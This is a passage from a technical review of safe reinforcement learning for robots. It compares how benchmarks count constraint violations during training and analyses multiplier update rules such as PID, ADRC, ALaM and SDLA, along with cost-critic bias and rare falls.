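| | SAC-LB | 44.5 | 120 | 2.4 million | 0.70, 0.27, 0.48 |
| | WCSAC | 1.3 | 93 | 1.8 million | 0.84, 0.56, 0.64 |
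| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | −1.6 | 27 | 0.5 million | 0.34, 0.34, 0.39 |
| | CPO | −0.4 | 43 | 0.1 million | 0.20, 0.19, 0.19 |
| | SAC-Lag | 25.7 | 57 | 0.6 million | 0.11, 0.07, 0.10 |
| | SAC-LB | 26.4 | 65 | 0.6 million | 0.11, 0.07, 0.12 |
| | WCSAC | −5.1 | 42 | 1.6 million | 0.47, 0.48, 0.34 |
| HopperVelocity | TRPO-Lagrangian | 868 | 15 | 1.7 million | 0.85, 0.46, 0.24 |
| | CPO | 531 | 19 | 1.2 million | 0.79, 0.31, 0.18 |
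| | SAC-Lag | 1,218 | 265 | 7.2 million | 0.61, 0.94, 0.97 |
| | SAC-LB | 1,175 | 369 | 7.3 million | 0.76, 0.84, 0.90 |
| | WCSAC | 458 | 75 | 1.9 million | 0.69, 0.42, 0.54 |

CPO had fewer unsafe steps than TRPO-Lagrangian on all three tasks, the reverse of their ranking in Safety Gym. On PointGoal1, CPO's low count is weak evidence of safe learning, because its return of −0.4 means the robot made no progress towards its goals. SAC-Lag earned a return of 25.7 on the same task, with about six times as many unsafe steps as CPO.

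The final costs in this table are noisy because each comes from only ten test episodes per seed. For example, CPO's final cost on PointGoal1 was 43. The worse half of its episodes averaged 85, exactly twice the overall mean before rounding, so the other half had no cost. A few different episodes could have moved the result to the other side of the limit.

For the on-policy methods, the longest streaks of unsafe steps usually shortened during training, which suggests the most prolonged violations happen early. The off-policy methods showed no such trend. On HopperVelocity, where a step is unsafe if the agent exceeds the speed limit, SAC-Lag's value rose from 0.61 in the first third of training to 0.97 in the last.

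However, EMCC depends on how many episodes each batch contains. The on-policy methods collected 10 or 20 episodes per batch and the off-policy methods only one, so taking the highest value per batch makes on-policy training look worse. Suppose the robot behaves the same way under both batch sizes, with a streak lasting half the episode in 5 percent of episodes and no violations in the rest. With one episode per batch, only half of the worst tenth of batches contain such a streak, and EMCC is 0.25. With ten episodes per batch, all of the worst tenth contain one, and EMCC is 0.5.

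A policy that learns to violate the constraint briefly in every episode can also have a low EMCC. Eckel and colleagues built a task called Circle2D, in which an agent moves towards the centre of a forbidden circle. Episodes last at most 50 steps, with a cost limit of 5. On three of the four levels, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to go straight through the forbidden region, and its final policies averaged nine unsafe steps per episode. Nine consecutive unsafe steps out of 50 give an EMCC of 0.18, and TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC of any algorithm late in training.

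### Longer runs with more seeds

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, used a faster simulator to run 500 million steps with ten seeds per task. They measured cumulative violation, which is the average of max(0, cost − d) over the training run, divided by the budget d. A value of 1 means the cost exceeded the budget by an average of 100 percent, with periods under budget counted as zero.

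They report this measure for PPO-Lagrangian, a version with PID control of the multiplier, P3O and FOCOPS, but did not test CPO. On a task where a humanoid has to keep below a speed limit, all four methods had final costs between 3 and 19, within the budget of 25. During training, every method except FOCOPS exceeded the budget, and FOCOPS barely learned to move. P3O exceeded the budget by more than 25 on average. With 2,000-step episodes, this adds up to more than 6 million units of cost above the budget over the run.

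On every task where either method violated the budget, the PID version violated it less than PPO-Lagrangian, although the two finished with similar results. Every method violated the constraint noticeably on two navigation tasks. Tomilin and colleagues attribute this to agents having to discover which behaviours are unsafe before they can avoid them. In *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that learn from images, PPO-Lagrangian's training cost fluctuated but stayed close to the budget.

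CRAX also helps in judging the older benchmarks, because Tomilin and colleagues trained each method with 20 seeds and calculated how precise the final scores would have been with fewer. The 95 percent confidence interval was about ±90 percent of the mean with two seeds, ±40 percent with three and ±22 percent with five. On two tasks, the interval was misleadingly narrower with three seeds than with all 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar scores. By this standard, the gap between CPO and the Lagrangian methods in Safety Gym looks reliable, because it is large and appears across 18 tasks. The rankings on individual tasks in GUARD or in the table from Eckel and colleagues are much less certain.

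### What each measure leaves out

An algorithm can finish training with a low cost per episode after causing most of its harm early, so final cost alone can be a misleading basis for choosing an algorithm to train on a physical arm. In Zhao and colleagues' results for a three-jointed arm, TRPO-SL, which corrects unsafe actions with a learned safety layer, had a final cost of 0.48 per episode, compared with 2.14 for TRPO-Lagrangian. Over the whole run, however, TRPO-SL had a total cost of about 69,000, twice as much as TRPO-Lagrangian. If its final cost had held throughout training, the total would have been only about 2,900. The actual total was higher mainly because TRPO-SL spent the first third of training without any constraint while it gathered data for its safety layer.

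Some measures taken during training have the same problem. *CSPO* counts how often the measured cost exceeds the budget, but only after the first 30 percent of training. This count can show whether an algorithm remains stable later on, but it excludes the period when the policy is least trained.

The cost rate includes early harm but can hide large swings in cost and differences in how long each violation lasts. On the hardest level of Circle2D, CPO and WCSAC both had a cost rate of 0.11, but in the last third of training CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50.

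Cumulative violation captures the swings above the budget but ignores any cost within it. In Walker Pathway, a CRAX task where a two-legged robot has to avoid stepping in hazard zones, no method exceeded the budget at any point, so the cumulative violation was zero. PPO-Lagrangian still finished with a cost of 16.6 per episode. At that level, a run of 500 million steps would have a total cost of about 4 million.

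Cost per episode can also mislead when episodes vary in length. In HopperVelocity, an episode ends early if the robot falls, so a robot that keeps falling before it can exceed the speed limit can look safe by this measure. During the first third of training, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost per episode than SAC-LB, partly because its episodes were much shorter. Its EMCC, which takes length into account, was higher, at 0.85 compared with 0.76.

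For a physical robot, the most useful record would be the total number of unsafe events at each stage of training, with the duration and severity of each. *SafeOR-Gym* comes close by plotting the average number of constraint violations per episode throughout training for eight algorithms, but its tasks come from operations research rather than robotics.

### From simulated counts to hardware

Benchmark counts measure how much unsafe experience an algorithm goes through while it learns, not how many accidents a laboratory would have. A hazard circle in Safety Gym has no physical effect, so the robot drives through it and training continues, which is how a single run can contain hundreds of thousands of unsafe steps. On hardware, the first serious collision might end the run, or bend a part and change how the robot moves afterward.

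The binary cost is also the same for a light touch and a crash at full speed. Damage depends on force, speed and which part of the robot makes contact, but a count of unsafe steps includes none of these. Ray and colleagues describe their tasks as inspired by practical safety problems in robotics, not as exact simulations of them. Their simulator's default lidar also computes readings from the true positions of objects, whereas a physical sensor can miss an obstacle or report it late.

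A robot's behavior during training can differ between simulators. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on a speed-limited ant robot in both CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium, with the same speed limit, cost budget and number of steps. Both runs ended with a return of about 3,000 and a cost near 25, but the robot reached its final level of reward after about 1 million steps in CRAX and 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium. It also overshot the budget by less in CRAX. The simulators handle contact with the ground differently, and the two versions of PPO were not identical. A physical ant robot would differ from both simulations in more ways than they differ from each other, so its violations during training could be well above or below either count.

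## Experiments on the multiplier: oscillation, delay and alternative update rules

Benchmarks count violations but rarely isolate their cause, because the algorithms they compare differ in several ways at once. Experiments that change only how the multiplier λ responds to cost are more informative. They test whether transient violations in Lagrangian methods can be explained by λ rising too late and then staying high for too long.

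### Why the plain update oscillates

The plain update adds α(J_C − d) to λ after every batch, so λ is in effect a running total of past violations. It keeps growing as long as the policy is over budget, even if the cost is already falling fast. λ therefore peaks when the cost returns to the budget, after the worst violation. By then the penalty is too high, and the cost drops well below the budget. λ then shrinks until it no longer restrains the policy, and the cost rises again.

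Stooke and colleagues observed this pattern with Safety Gym's Doggo robot. The cost and the multiplier λ oscillated throughout training, with λ a quarter of a cycle behind. Badly tuned integral control, a type of feedback that responds only to accumulated error, behaves the same way.

The mathematics goes back to a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr. Let x be the policy's parameters, f(x) the quantity to minimize (here the negative of the return), and g(x) = J_C − d. If training takes very small steps, it follows

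ẋ = −∇f − λ∇g and λ̇ = αg

where a dot means the rate of change. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

ẍ + Aẋ + αg∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

This has the same form as the equation for a weight on a spring. The term αg∇g pulls the parameters back towards the budget, and Aẋ acts as friction. Raising α strengthens the pull but doesn't add friction. Platt and Barr showed that the oscillation dies out if A is positive definite, meaning that the friction opposes movement in every direction. A depends on the curvature of the return and the cost, and it is not guaranteed to be positive definite for a neural network policy.

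A model with two variables shows what happens with no friction at all. Let e be the cost minus the budget, and let I be λ minus its balance point, the value at which the cost would stay constant. Each update computes

e ← e − 0.1·I

I ← I + 0.1·e

with the old values on the right-hand side of both lines. Suppose e starts at 10 and I at 0. The cost reaches the budget after about 16 updates, but by then I has climbed to 10.8, so the cost continues down to 11.7 below the budget. After 63 updates the cycle is complete and the cost is 13.7 above the budget, higher than at the start. The swings grow by a factor of √(1 + 0.1²) per update, or about 0.5 percent. In a real run they cannot grow forever, because neither λ nor the cost can fall below zero.

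Replacing I with I + e in the first line makes the penalty depend on the current excess as well as the accumulated one. The swings now shrink by about 4.6 percent per update. The cost reaches the budget after 12 updates, falls at most 3.4 below it, and next peaks 0.7 above it. The excesses before the first crossing add up to 58, compared with 108 in the original version, and those in the second period over budget add up to about 14, compared with 275.

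### Delay, starting value and step size

A slow multiplier causes violations even without oscillation, as the λ\*/α minimum shows. With a gain of 0.001 and a steady excess of 25, λ grows by 0.025 per update and takes 40 updates to rise from 0 to 1. At 30 episodes per update, that is 1,200 episodes, or 6 hours and 40 minutes for a robot whose episodes last 20 seconds. Over that time, the robot incurs 30,000 units of cost beyond the budget.

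Many implementations divide the policy's objective by 1 + λ, which keeps policy updates a similar size when λ is large. The reward then has weight 1/(1 + λ) and the cost has weight λ/(1 + λ). The sample code in *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for the safe reinforcement learning library SafePO, uses this scaling and starts λ at 0.001. The cost therefore has about 0.1 percent of the total weight in the first policy update, and would have half of it at λ = 1.

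The same code sets the multiplier's learning rate to 0.035. In the plain formula, an excess of 25 would then raise λ by 0.875 per update, and λ would pass 1 after two updates. If an optimizer such as Adam, which normalizes the size of each step, applied the same learning rate, λ would rise by about 0.035 per update whether the excess was 2 or 200, and would need about 29 updates to reach 1. Copying a learning rate from one implementation to another could therefore make the multiplier respond much more slowly than expected.

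The *Lagrangian Methods* page for the OmniSafe library warns that a large starting value or learning rate for the multiplier λ can lead to low reward, while small ones can lead to constraint violations. A good starting value also helps only for a while. Stooke and colleagues point out that λ can drift from its optimal value even if it starts there, because each update optimizes the policy only partially. The pressure on cost also changes as the robot learns, as it did when the ant in the 2017 CPO experiments began to run.

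The scale of the reward also affects how quickly λ adapts. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, the optimal policy stays the same, but the λ it requires is ten times larger. With an unchanged gain, λ takes about ten times as long to reach that value. Stooke and colleagues confirmed this on PointGoal1, where scaling the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10 produced very different training curves. When they rescaled the cost gradient at each update to match the length of the reward gradient, the curves became nearly identical. This is an easy precaution for a physical robot, whose reward units are usually arbitrary.

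### Proportional and derivative control

Stooke and colleagues replaced the plain update with a PID controller, a standard industrial design whose name stands for proportional, integral and derivative. After each batch it computes the current excess Δ = J_C − d and the accumulated excess I ← max(0, I + Δ). It then sets

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·max(0, J_C − J_C,prev))

where J_C,prev is an earlier measured cost and the three gains K_P, K_I and K_D are constants. Setting K_P and K_D to zero recovers the plain method.

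Suppose d = 25, K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.1, and the cost has settled at 25 with I = 100, so that λ = 1. If the cost then jumps to 35, the proportional term contributes 1, the integral term 1.1 and the derivative term 1, so PID raises λ to 3.1. The plain update would raise it only to 1.1. If the next batch has a cost of 30, PID lowers λ to 1.65, because the excess has halved and the derivative term is zero when the cost falls. The plain update would raise λ again, to 1.15.

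The proportional term responds immediately and provides the missing friction by adding β∇g∇gᵀ to the matrix A, where β is the strength of the term. This addition can never make the friction negative. The derivative term responds while the cost is still rising, even if the policy is within budget, although the analysis suggests it can also cause instability. The integral term is still necessary because without it the policy could settle permanently above the budget.

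Stooke and colleagues combined this controller with PPO on four Safety Gym tasks (PointGoal1, CarButton1, DoggoGoal2 and DoggoButton1). The plain method oscillated or overshot in most of the environments they tried. They varied K_I over several orders of magnitude, with K_P set to 0, 0.25 or 1, and averaged four runs per setting. On DoggoGoal2, the proportional term reduced most oscillations to the level of random noise for any K_I above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high for any K_I below 0.1, so the usable gains span a roughly thousandfold range.

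Proportional control lowered the summed excess on all four tasks whenever K_I was below 0.1. On DoggoGoal2 it also gave combinations of high return and low summed excess that no plain setting achieved.

Raising K_I alone also reduced the oscillations. As K_I increased on DoggoGoal2, they became faster and smaller until they disappeared. This differs from the simulations in the previous theoretical work, where a higher learning rate only made them faster. However, the high gain lowered the return. On DoggoButton1, K_I = 0.1 made the cost's weight λ/(1 + λ) jump between its extremes, so the policy alternated between only pursuing reward and only avoiding cost. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, the weight was fairly steady and the robot could improve its reward in every update.

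Derivative control removed the remaining overshoot on DoggoButton1. In two further tests, Stooke and colleagues loosened the limit after 5 million steps, from 10 to 35 on PointGoal1 and from 50 to 100 on CarButton1. The derivative term made the cost rise more gradually towards the new limit. A gradual rise could be useful on hardware, where a supervisor might relax a strict limit in stages and would want time to intervene.

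Noise limits how quickly such a controller can respond. Each batch had 13,312 steps, so only about a dozen full episodes contributed to the measured cost. Stooke and colleagues smoothed the proportional term with a moving average that gives 95 percent of its weight to past values, so the measurements in it are on average 19 updates old. That is about 250,000 steps, or 1.4 hours for a robot at 50 commands per second. The limits were also generous, since a limit of 200 on DoggoButton1 allows a fifth of all steps to be unsafe, or 8 million in a run of 40 million.

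### Disagreement about PID and the choice of gains

Other researchers have had mixed results with PID. It reduced violations in the CRAX benchmark, but Sootla and colleagues found no significant difference between PID and TRPO-Lagrangian even after considerable tuning. On a car navigation task, with K_I = 0.01 and K_P = 0.1, the mean cost during training was 13.7 for PID and 16.7 for TRPO-Lagrangian, but the 99th percentile was 83 for PID and 64 for TRPO-Lagrangian.

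Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) made the most extensive comparison in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They first measured how return and cost depend on λ by training PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10. They used eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, ten seeds per setting and 35 million steps per run. The best value of λ depended heavily on the task.

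In theory, a fixed λ selects the point on the return–cost curve where one extra unit of cost raises return by λ units. Where the curve is nearly straight, this rate is almost the same for many policies, so a tiny change in λ can cause a large change in cost. The robot with two gaits is an extreme case, since it switches completely from one gait to the other as λ passes 5.

Spoor and colleagues then compared the plain update with PID at two cost limits per task. The table gives their navigation results, averaged over the last 5 percent of training.

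| Task | Limit | Plain: return | Plain: cost | PID: return | PID: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 10 | 42.4 | 9.6 | 41.3 | 4.1 |
| PointCircle1 | 25 | 41.8 | 19.9 | 46.1 | 23.4 |
| PointGoal1 | 10 | 6.6 | 9.1 | 22.3 | 27.5 |
| PointGoal1 | 25 | 22.8 | 25.5 | 24.7 | 30.8 |
| PointButton1 | 10 | 0.5 | 7.8 | 3.8 | 15.6 |
| PointButton1 | 25 | 5.6 | 26.7 | 5.4 | 24.9 |
| PointPush1 | 10 | 0.6 | 8.9 | 2.0 | 10.7 |
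| PointPush1 | 25 | 4.4 | 25.4 | 5.5 | 20.4 |

The plain update finished within the limit in five of these eight settings, and PID did in four. Spoor and colleagues conclude that neither is consistently better and that the ranking depends on the limit. Even policies trained with the fixed multiplier they selected as best for each limit exceeded that limit in four of the eight settings.

Their PID gains probably explain part of this result. They set K_P and K_I to 0.0001 and K_D to zero, whereas Stooke and colleagues used a K_P of 0.25 or 1. Even if scaling made Stooke and colleagues' costs ten times smaller, their proportional gain was in effect at least 250 times stronger. With a K_P of 0.0001, an excess of 25 adds only 0.0025 to λ, which provides almost no damping. The integral term would need 400 updates at that excess to raise λ to 1. On PointGoal1, PID finished with similar costs, 27.5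 and 30.8, under limits of 10 and 25, as would be expected if the multiplier rose this slowly. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the gains matter than that damping does not work.

With the plain update, lowering the limit from 25 to 10 did not reduce the return on PointCircle1 but reduced it by about 70 percent on PointGoal1. A laboratory could map this trade-off in simulation before choosing a limit for the real robot. Mapping it on hardware is hardly possible, because the 250 fixed-multiplier runs for a single task total 8.75 billion steps, or about five and a half years at 50 steps per second.

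### Tightening the budget gradually

The ADRC-Lagrangian method, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2026, borrows from active disturbance rejection control. It makes two changes to PID. The first replaces the fixed budget d with a moving target r that starts at the policy's current cost and falls smoothly to d. If the cost is initially constant at x₀, the target after time t is

r(t) = d + (x₀ − d)(1 + c·t)e^(−ct)

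where c sets the speed. For a policy that starts at a cost of 75 with d = 25 and c = 0.1, the target is about 45 after 20 units of time and 27 after 50. This prevents a large initial excess from driving λ so high that the cost later swings back and forth.

The second change is an observer, a small calculation that estimates how much the cost is changing for reasons other than λ, such as noise or the robot's own learning. The controller then adjusts λ to cancel that estimated disturbance. When the target is constant, the full formula reduces to a PID controller with

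K_P = k₁ + ωk₂, K_I = ωk₁ and K_D = k₂ + ω

where k₁ and k₂ are the controller's gains and ω is the observer's. The observer therefore does not add a new kind of response to cost. Its practical benefit is that the method chooses ω automatically from measured changes in cost, so the designer no longer has to tune three separate gains.

Zhang and colleagues recorded the percentage of training during which the cost exceeded the limit, using five seeds per method. The table compares the three update rules for four underlying algorithms on two tasks. DDPG and TD3 are off-policy algorithms.

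| Algorithm | CarPush: plain, PID, ADRC | RacecarGoal: plain, PID, ADRC |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68, 62, 42 | 81, 72, 47 |
| TRPO | 55, 45, 29 | 64, 49, 34 |
| DDPG | 66, 52, 47 | 71, 72, 68 |
| TD3 | 81, 70, 41 | 75, 73, 71 |

ADRC has the lowest violation rate in every case, but the improvement nearly disappears for the off-policy algorithms on RacecarGoal. The average size of the violations also fell. For PPO on RacecarGoal, it was 31 with the plain update, 27 with PID and 12 with ADRC.

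The results vary a lot between runs. For PPO on RacecarGoal, the standard deviations of the violation rates are around 20 percentage points. Plain TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on RacecarGoal 64 percent of the time in the main comparison but 87 percent in the sensitivity tests. This 23-point difference is comparable to many of the improvements from ADRC. The consistent ranking across algorithms and tasks is stronger evidence than any single comparison.

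ADRC still depends on tuning. When Zhang and colleagues varied k₁ for PPO on RacecarGoal, the violation rate was 20 percent at 0.01, 33 percent at 0.1 and 70 percent at 1. All three were below PID's 79 percent, but a poor choice of k₁ would lose most of the benefit. Removing the moving target raised the rate from 33 to 65 percent, and removing the automatic observer gain raised it to 54 percent.

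The moving target is poorly suited to physical robots because, by design, it allows costs above the budget early in training. In the earlier example, the allowed excess adds up to 2 × 50/0.1 = 1,000 over the schedule. If one unit of time is one update of 30 episodes, that is 30,000 units of cost. The moving target still reduced measured violations because the plain and PID versions exceeded the budget by more and for longer. Starting from a policy that is already safe would avoid the problem, because the target would never need to exceed the budget.

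### A separate multiplier for each state

A single λ penalizes a fall equally everywhere, so it can make a robot too cautious on open ground and still not cautious enough near a ledge. Some methods with state-wise constraints therefore train a neural network that outputs a multiplier λ(x) for each state x. One of these methods, Feasible Actor-Critic, oscillated noticeably during training.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* why a multiplier network can make the oscillation worse. Raising the penalty in a dangerous state also raises it in similar states that may be safe. As the policy changes, the robot visits different states, and training on those can erase the penalty for a hazard that still exists. If the robot returns to that hazard, the network has to learn the penalty again from new violations.

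Their method, ALaM, makes two changes. It adds the squared penalty of the augmented Lagrangian methods described earlier, now separately for each state. The effective multiplier becomes

max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x))

where F(x) measures expected future violations from state x and ρ is the strength of the squared penalty. If λ(x) = 2, ρ = 0.5 and a new policy raises F(x) to 3, the effective multiplier is 3.5 straight away. ALaM then trains the network by regression, with 3.5 as the target for that state. Ordinary gradient updates to the network's weights can change its output by more or less than the dual update calls for, and regression to an explicit target corrects this.

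Zhang, Yang and colleagues combined ALaM with soft actor-critic and report better safety, higher return and more stable training than earlier methods. Their convergence proof requires the return to be concave in the policy and the violation measure to be convex, which they acknowledge. The proof also assumes that the network can represent the multiplier exactly.

The implementation is also limited by its choice of F(x), the discounted number of future unsafe steps, which cannot be negative. The target λ(x) + ρF(x) is therefore never below the current λ(x), apart from errors in the critic. This removes one source of oscillation, since the target does not fall after a few safe batches. However, if the critic wrongly predicts danger in a state, nothing directly lowers the penalty there afterward, so a robot could learn to avoid ground it could cross safely.

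### Setting the multiplier from the current batch

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do away with the running total. Their method, SDLA, calculates λ afresh after each batch by minimizing

τ·log(mean of e^((R − λC)/τ)) + λ(d − c̄) + λ²/(2β)

over values of λ between 0 and 10. R and C are the return and cost of each episode, c̄ is the batch's average cost, and τ and β are constants. The first term gives extra weight to episodes with a high return after the penalty. If those episodes are also the costly ones, λ rises before the average cost reaches the budget. The last term keeps λ from jumping between its two extremes when the cost crosses a threshold.

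The formula is easiest to understand when every episode has the same cost c. It then reduces to

λ = β(2c − d)

as long as this is between 0 and 10. With d = 25 and the default β = 0.1, the penalty starts at a cost of 12.5 and reaches 1.5 at a cost of 20 and 2.5 at the budget. This is proportional control with a threshold of half the budget. Since λ does not accumulate past violations, it falls as soon as the cost does.

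Without an integral term, however, the policy can settle over budget. In the equal-cost case, a task that needs a multiplier of 2 settles at a cost of 22.5, but one that needs a multiplier of 5 settles at 37.5. The policy stays within a budget of 25 only if the task needs a multiplier of at most βd = 2.5. The paper's proofs also allow an excess over the budget, which shrinks as β increases. So although SDLA removes the multiplier's step size, it still requires a suitable β.

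Yu and colleagues compared complete training logs for PPO-Lagrangian and PPO with SDLA on two simulated walking robots with speed limits, using five runs per method and a budget of 25.

| Measure over the whole run | Ant: PPO-Lagrangian | Ant: SDLA | Walker2d: PPO-Lagrangian | Walker2d: SDLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates over budget | 38.7% | 6.7% | 41.7% | 13.0% |
| Average excess, counting updates within budget as zero | 3.25 | 0.18 | 4.90 | 1.41 |
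| Consecutive updates that cross the budget | 5.2% | 3.4% | 9.0% | 4.0% |
| Average change in λ per update | 0.0075 | 0.0865 | 0.0115 | 0.1154 |

SDLA changed λ about ten times as much per update but had far fewer violations, so a smooth multiplier curve does not show that training is safe. This supports the view that delay causes much of the constraint violation, because a slow-moving multiplier can look stable while the cost exceeds its limit.

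Part of the improvement may come from targeting a lower cost. A method that holds the cost at the budget will slightly exceed it in about half of all updates because of random noise. On Ant, PPO-Lagrangian finished at a cost of 22.5 and SDLA at 19.7, with almost the same reward. The logs don't include PPO-Lagrangian with a stricter internal budget or a PID controller.

Yu and colleagues tested a variant of SDLA in which the multiplier starts rising at the same threshold but the formula uses d/2 in place of d − c̄. The variant exceeded the budget in 24.8 percent of updates on Ant, so a fixed safety margin does not account for the whole effect. On Swimmer, a snake-like robot, the variant exceeded the budget in 74.1 percent of updates and SDLA in 27.1 percent, though SDLA's final cost was within the budget, at 20.4.

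SDLA was also tested on the HASARD benchmark and compared with published runs of other methods. Its final cost was below the budget in all 18 settings. PID's final cost was within about 5 percent of the budget in 16 settings, sometimes slightly above it, and well below it in the other two. SDLA usually finished further below the budget than PID, yet it earned more reward than every other method that met the budget. Final costs do not show whether SDLA also had fewer violations than PID during training.

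### Tuning without a simulator

All of these experiments took place in simulation, and Zhang and colleagues list tests on real robots as future work. The studies also used different tasks, limits and gains, so their results do not show which new rule is best. A useful next experiment would be to run PID, ADRC and SDLA on the same tasks with comparable tuning, and report the summed excess from the first update onwards.

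Tuning the multiplier also causes violations. Each point in the gain comparison by Stooke and colleagues averages four complete runs, and many of the settings they tried oscillated badly. A laboratory that tuned on hardware would have to count the robot's falls under every failed setting as well as those in the final run. It could tune in simulation instead, but the right gain depends on the size of the rewards, the noise in the measured cost and how quickly the robot learns, all of which may differ on the real machine. Rescaling the gradients helps only with differences in reward size.

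Even a well-tuned rule leaves many violations. The Ant logs have 500 entries for 10 million steps, or 20 full-length episodes per update. At a violation rate of 6.7 percent, SDLA still ran over-budget policies for about 670 episodes. No update rule can affect the first batch, because λ has no effect until the policy changes. After that, the accuracy of λ is limited by the accuracy of the measured cost, and PID, ADRC and SDLA will all tend to lower the penalty after a batch that happens to contain no falls.

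## Late and inaccurate cost estimates, and costs that are rare and binary

A Lagrangian method uses two estimates of cost. It updates λ using the average cost per episode, and it uses a cost critic to determine which actions λ discourages. PPO-Lagrangian normally computes the average from the costs in its latest batch. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) studies off-policy methods that use the critic for both estimates, so a single error in the critic can distort both.

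Even when λ is correct, an error in the cost critic can reverse the direction of a policy update. Suppose λ = 20 and a long stride has a reward advantage of 3 but adds 0.3 expected falls. Its net advantage is 3 − 20 × 0.3 = −3, so the update should make the stride less probable. If the critic predicts only 0.1 extra falls, the estimated net advantage is 3 − 20 × 0.1 = 1, and the update makes the stride more probable.

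When the critic's estimates are also used to update the multiplier λ, small errors matter more for cost than for reward. Wu and colleagues point out that a reward critic can be far off and still improve the policy, as long as it ranks actions correctly. The update to λ, however, compares the estimated cost with a fixed budget. If the true cost is 26, the budget is 25 and the estimate is 24, λ falls when it should rise.

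### How the critic falls behind the policy

Each update changes how the robot moves, but the critic's data come from before the update. An on-policy critic is one batch behind. An off-policy critic also trains on data from much earlier policies, perhaps from when the robot could only walk. Once the robot starts to run, it reaches stances that hardly appear in those data, and the critic has to extrapolate. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) gives a similar example from manipulation. A cautious policy rarely takes actions such as dragging a bag along a table, so a critic trained only on its data gives poor estimates for those actions when another policy chooses them.

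Even with suitable data, the critic needs time to connect a fall with its causes. Temporal-difference learning corrects each prediction using the prediction for the next step:

Q_C(s, a) ← Q_C(s, a) + α·(c + γ·Q_C(s′, a′) − Q_C(s, a))

Here s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and α is the critic's learning rate. Suppose a certain stumble always leads to a fall ten steps later (0.2 seconds at 50 commands per second). The critic starts at zero, with α = 0.1 and, for simplicity, γ = 1. The first pass through the data raises the predicted cost only for the last step before the fall, to 0.1. The second pass reaches the step before that, and so on. The true value for the stumble is 1, but the predicted cost is only 0.02 after 50 passes and 0.55 after 100, and the policy keeps changing in the meantime.

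### Why a policy finds the underestimated actions

A policy that minimizes predicted cost moves towards actions with low predictions. Some of these actions are safe, and others only look safe because of an error in the critic. Wu and colleagues express this with an older result by Thrun and Schwartz. If the critic's errors average zero,

E[min over a of (Q_C(s, a) + error)] ≤ min over a of Q_C(s, a)

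Suppose the robot can choose among ten strides that each add 0.2 expected falls, and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest of the ten predictions is then 0.12 on average. Each prediction is also used in the training target for the step before it, so the bias accumulates. If the bias lowers every target by 0.001, the total error can approach 0.1 at γ = 0.99. Taking the chosen stride would reveal the error, but perhaps only after the robot falls.

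Wu and colleagues measured this bias in SAC-Lag by comparing the critic's predictions with the average discounted cost of 100 test episodes. On both example tasks, the critic severely underestimated cost and the policy satisfied the constraint poorly. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with 1,000 episodes for CPO and the PID-Lagrangian method. Both critics underestimated cost throughout training, so the problem also affects on-policy methods.

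It is less clear how much this bias affects the policy. If a critic underestimates the future cost of every state by the same amount, the error almost cancels when the algorithm subtracts one prediction from another to compute an advantage. The bias does harm when the critic underestimates the cost of dangerous states more than that of safe ones.

Gao and colleagues therefore raise the predicted cost only near known unsafe states. Their method, MICE, stores unsafe states in memory and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. Each of the ten nearest stored states contributes 0.001/(l² + 0.001), where l is its distance, and the extra cost is the square root of the sum. Before normalization, ten neighbours at a distance of 0.03 give an extra cost of about 2.3, and at 0.3 they give 0.33. The weight on this extra cost rises when the critic underestimates costs and falls when it overestimates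 them.

In tests with six seeds and a budget of 25, MICE reduced violations on navigation tasks and kept the cost within budget throughout training on four speed-limited robots. Replacing the extra cost with a constant worked worse, and a constant of 5 led to more frequent violations than a constant of 3. This fits the idea that it matters where the bias is, because a constant does not change which actions look safest. However, the memory holds unsafe states that the previous policy visited, so it would contain little for a robot that rarely falls.

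### One fall in 200 episodes

Suppose the legged robot has a 0.5 percent chance of falling in each episode, and the laboratory allows one fall in 1,000 episodes, so d = 0.001. The policy's fall rate is five times the limit. Yet a batch of 30 episodes has a probability of 0.995^30, or 86 percent, of containing no falls, in which case the measured cost is zero and λ goes down or stays at zero. About 13 percent of batches contain exactly one fall, which gives a measured cost of 0.033, almost seven times the true rate.

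The average of these measurements is correct, but λ may respond to it far too slowly. If the risky gait earns 5 more units of reward per episode than a careful one that never falls, λ has to exceed 5/0.005 = 1,000 to make the careful gait worthwhile. With a step size of 0.05, λ rises by an average of only 0.0002 per update, so reaching 1,000 would take about 5 million updates.

Counting each fall as 1,000 units of cost, with a budget of 1, reduces the required λ to 1. A single fall then raises λ from 0 to 1.6, and the robot switches to the careful gait. Each batch without a fall lowers λ by 0.05. After 13 such batches, or a little over two hours at 20 seconds per episode, λ is below 1 and the robot goes back to the risky gait. The new scale makes λ, which hardly moved before, depend on when the robot last fell.

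Rare falls cause a different problem for the critic. The robot takes 200,000 steps per fall on average. Even if the danger is recognizable for the last 50 steps before a fall, those steps make up only 0.025 percent of the data, so a critic that predicts zero everywhere has a very small average error. In a batch without falls, all the observed costs are zero, so training can also lower the predictions for dangerous stances that happened not to lead to a fall.

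A single fall provides a strong signal, but its cause is unclear. It could be the length of the stride, a slippery patch or the preceding turn. If the algorithm uses observed outcomes with γ = 0.99, an action 50 steps before the fall receives a discounted cost of 0.6, whether or not it contributed. The update may therefore discourage harmless actions along with the harmful one.

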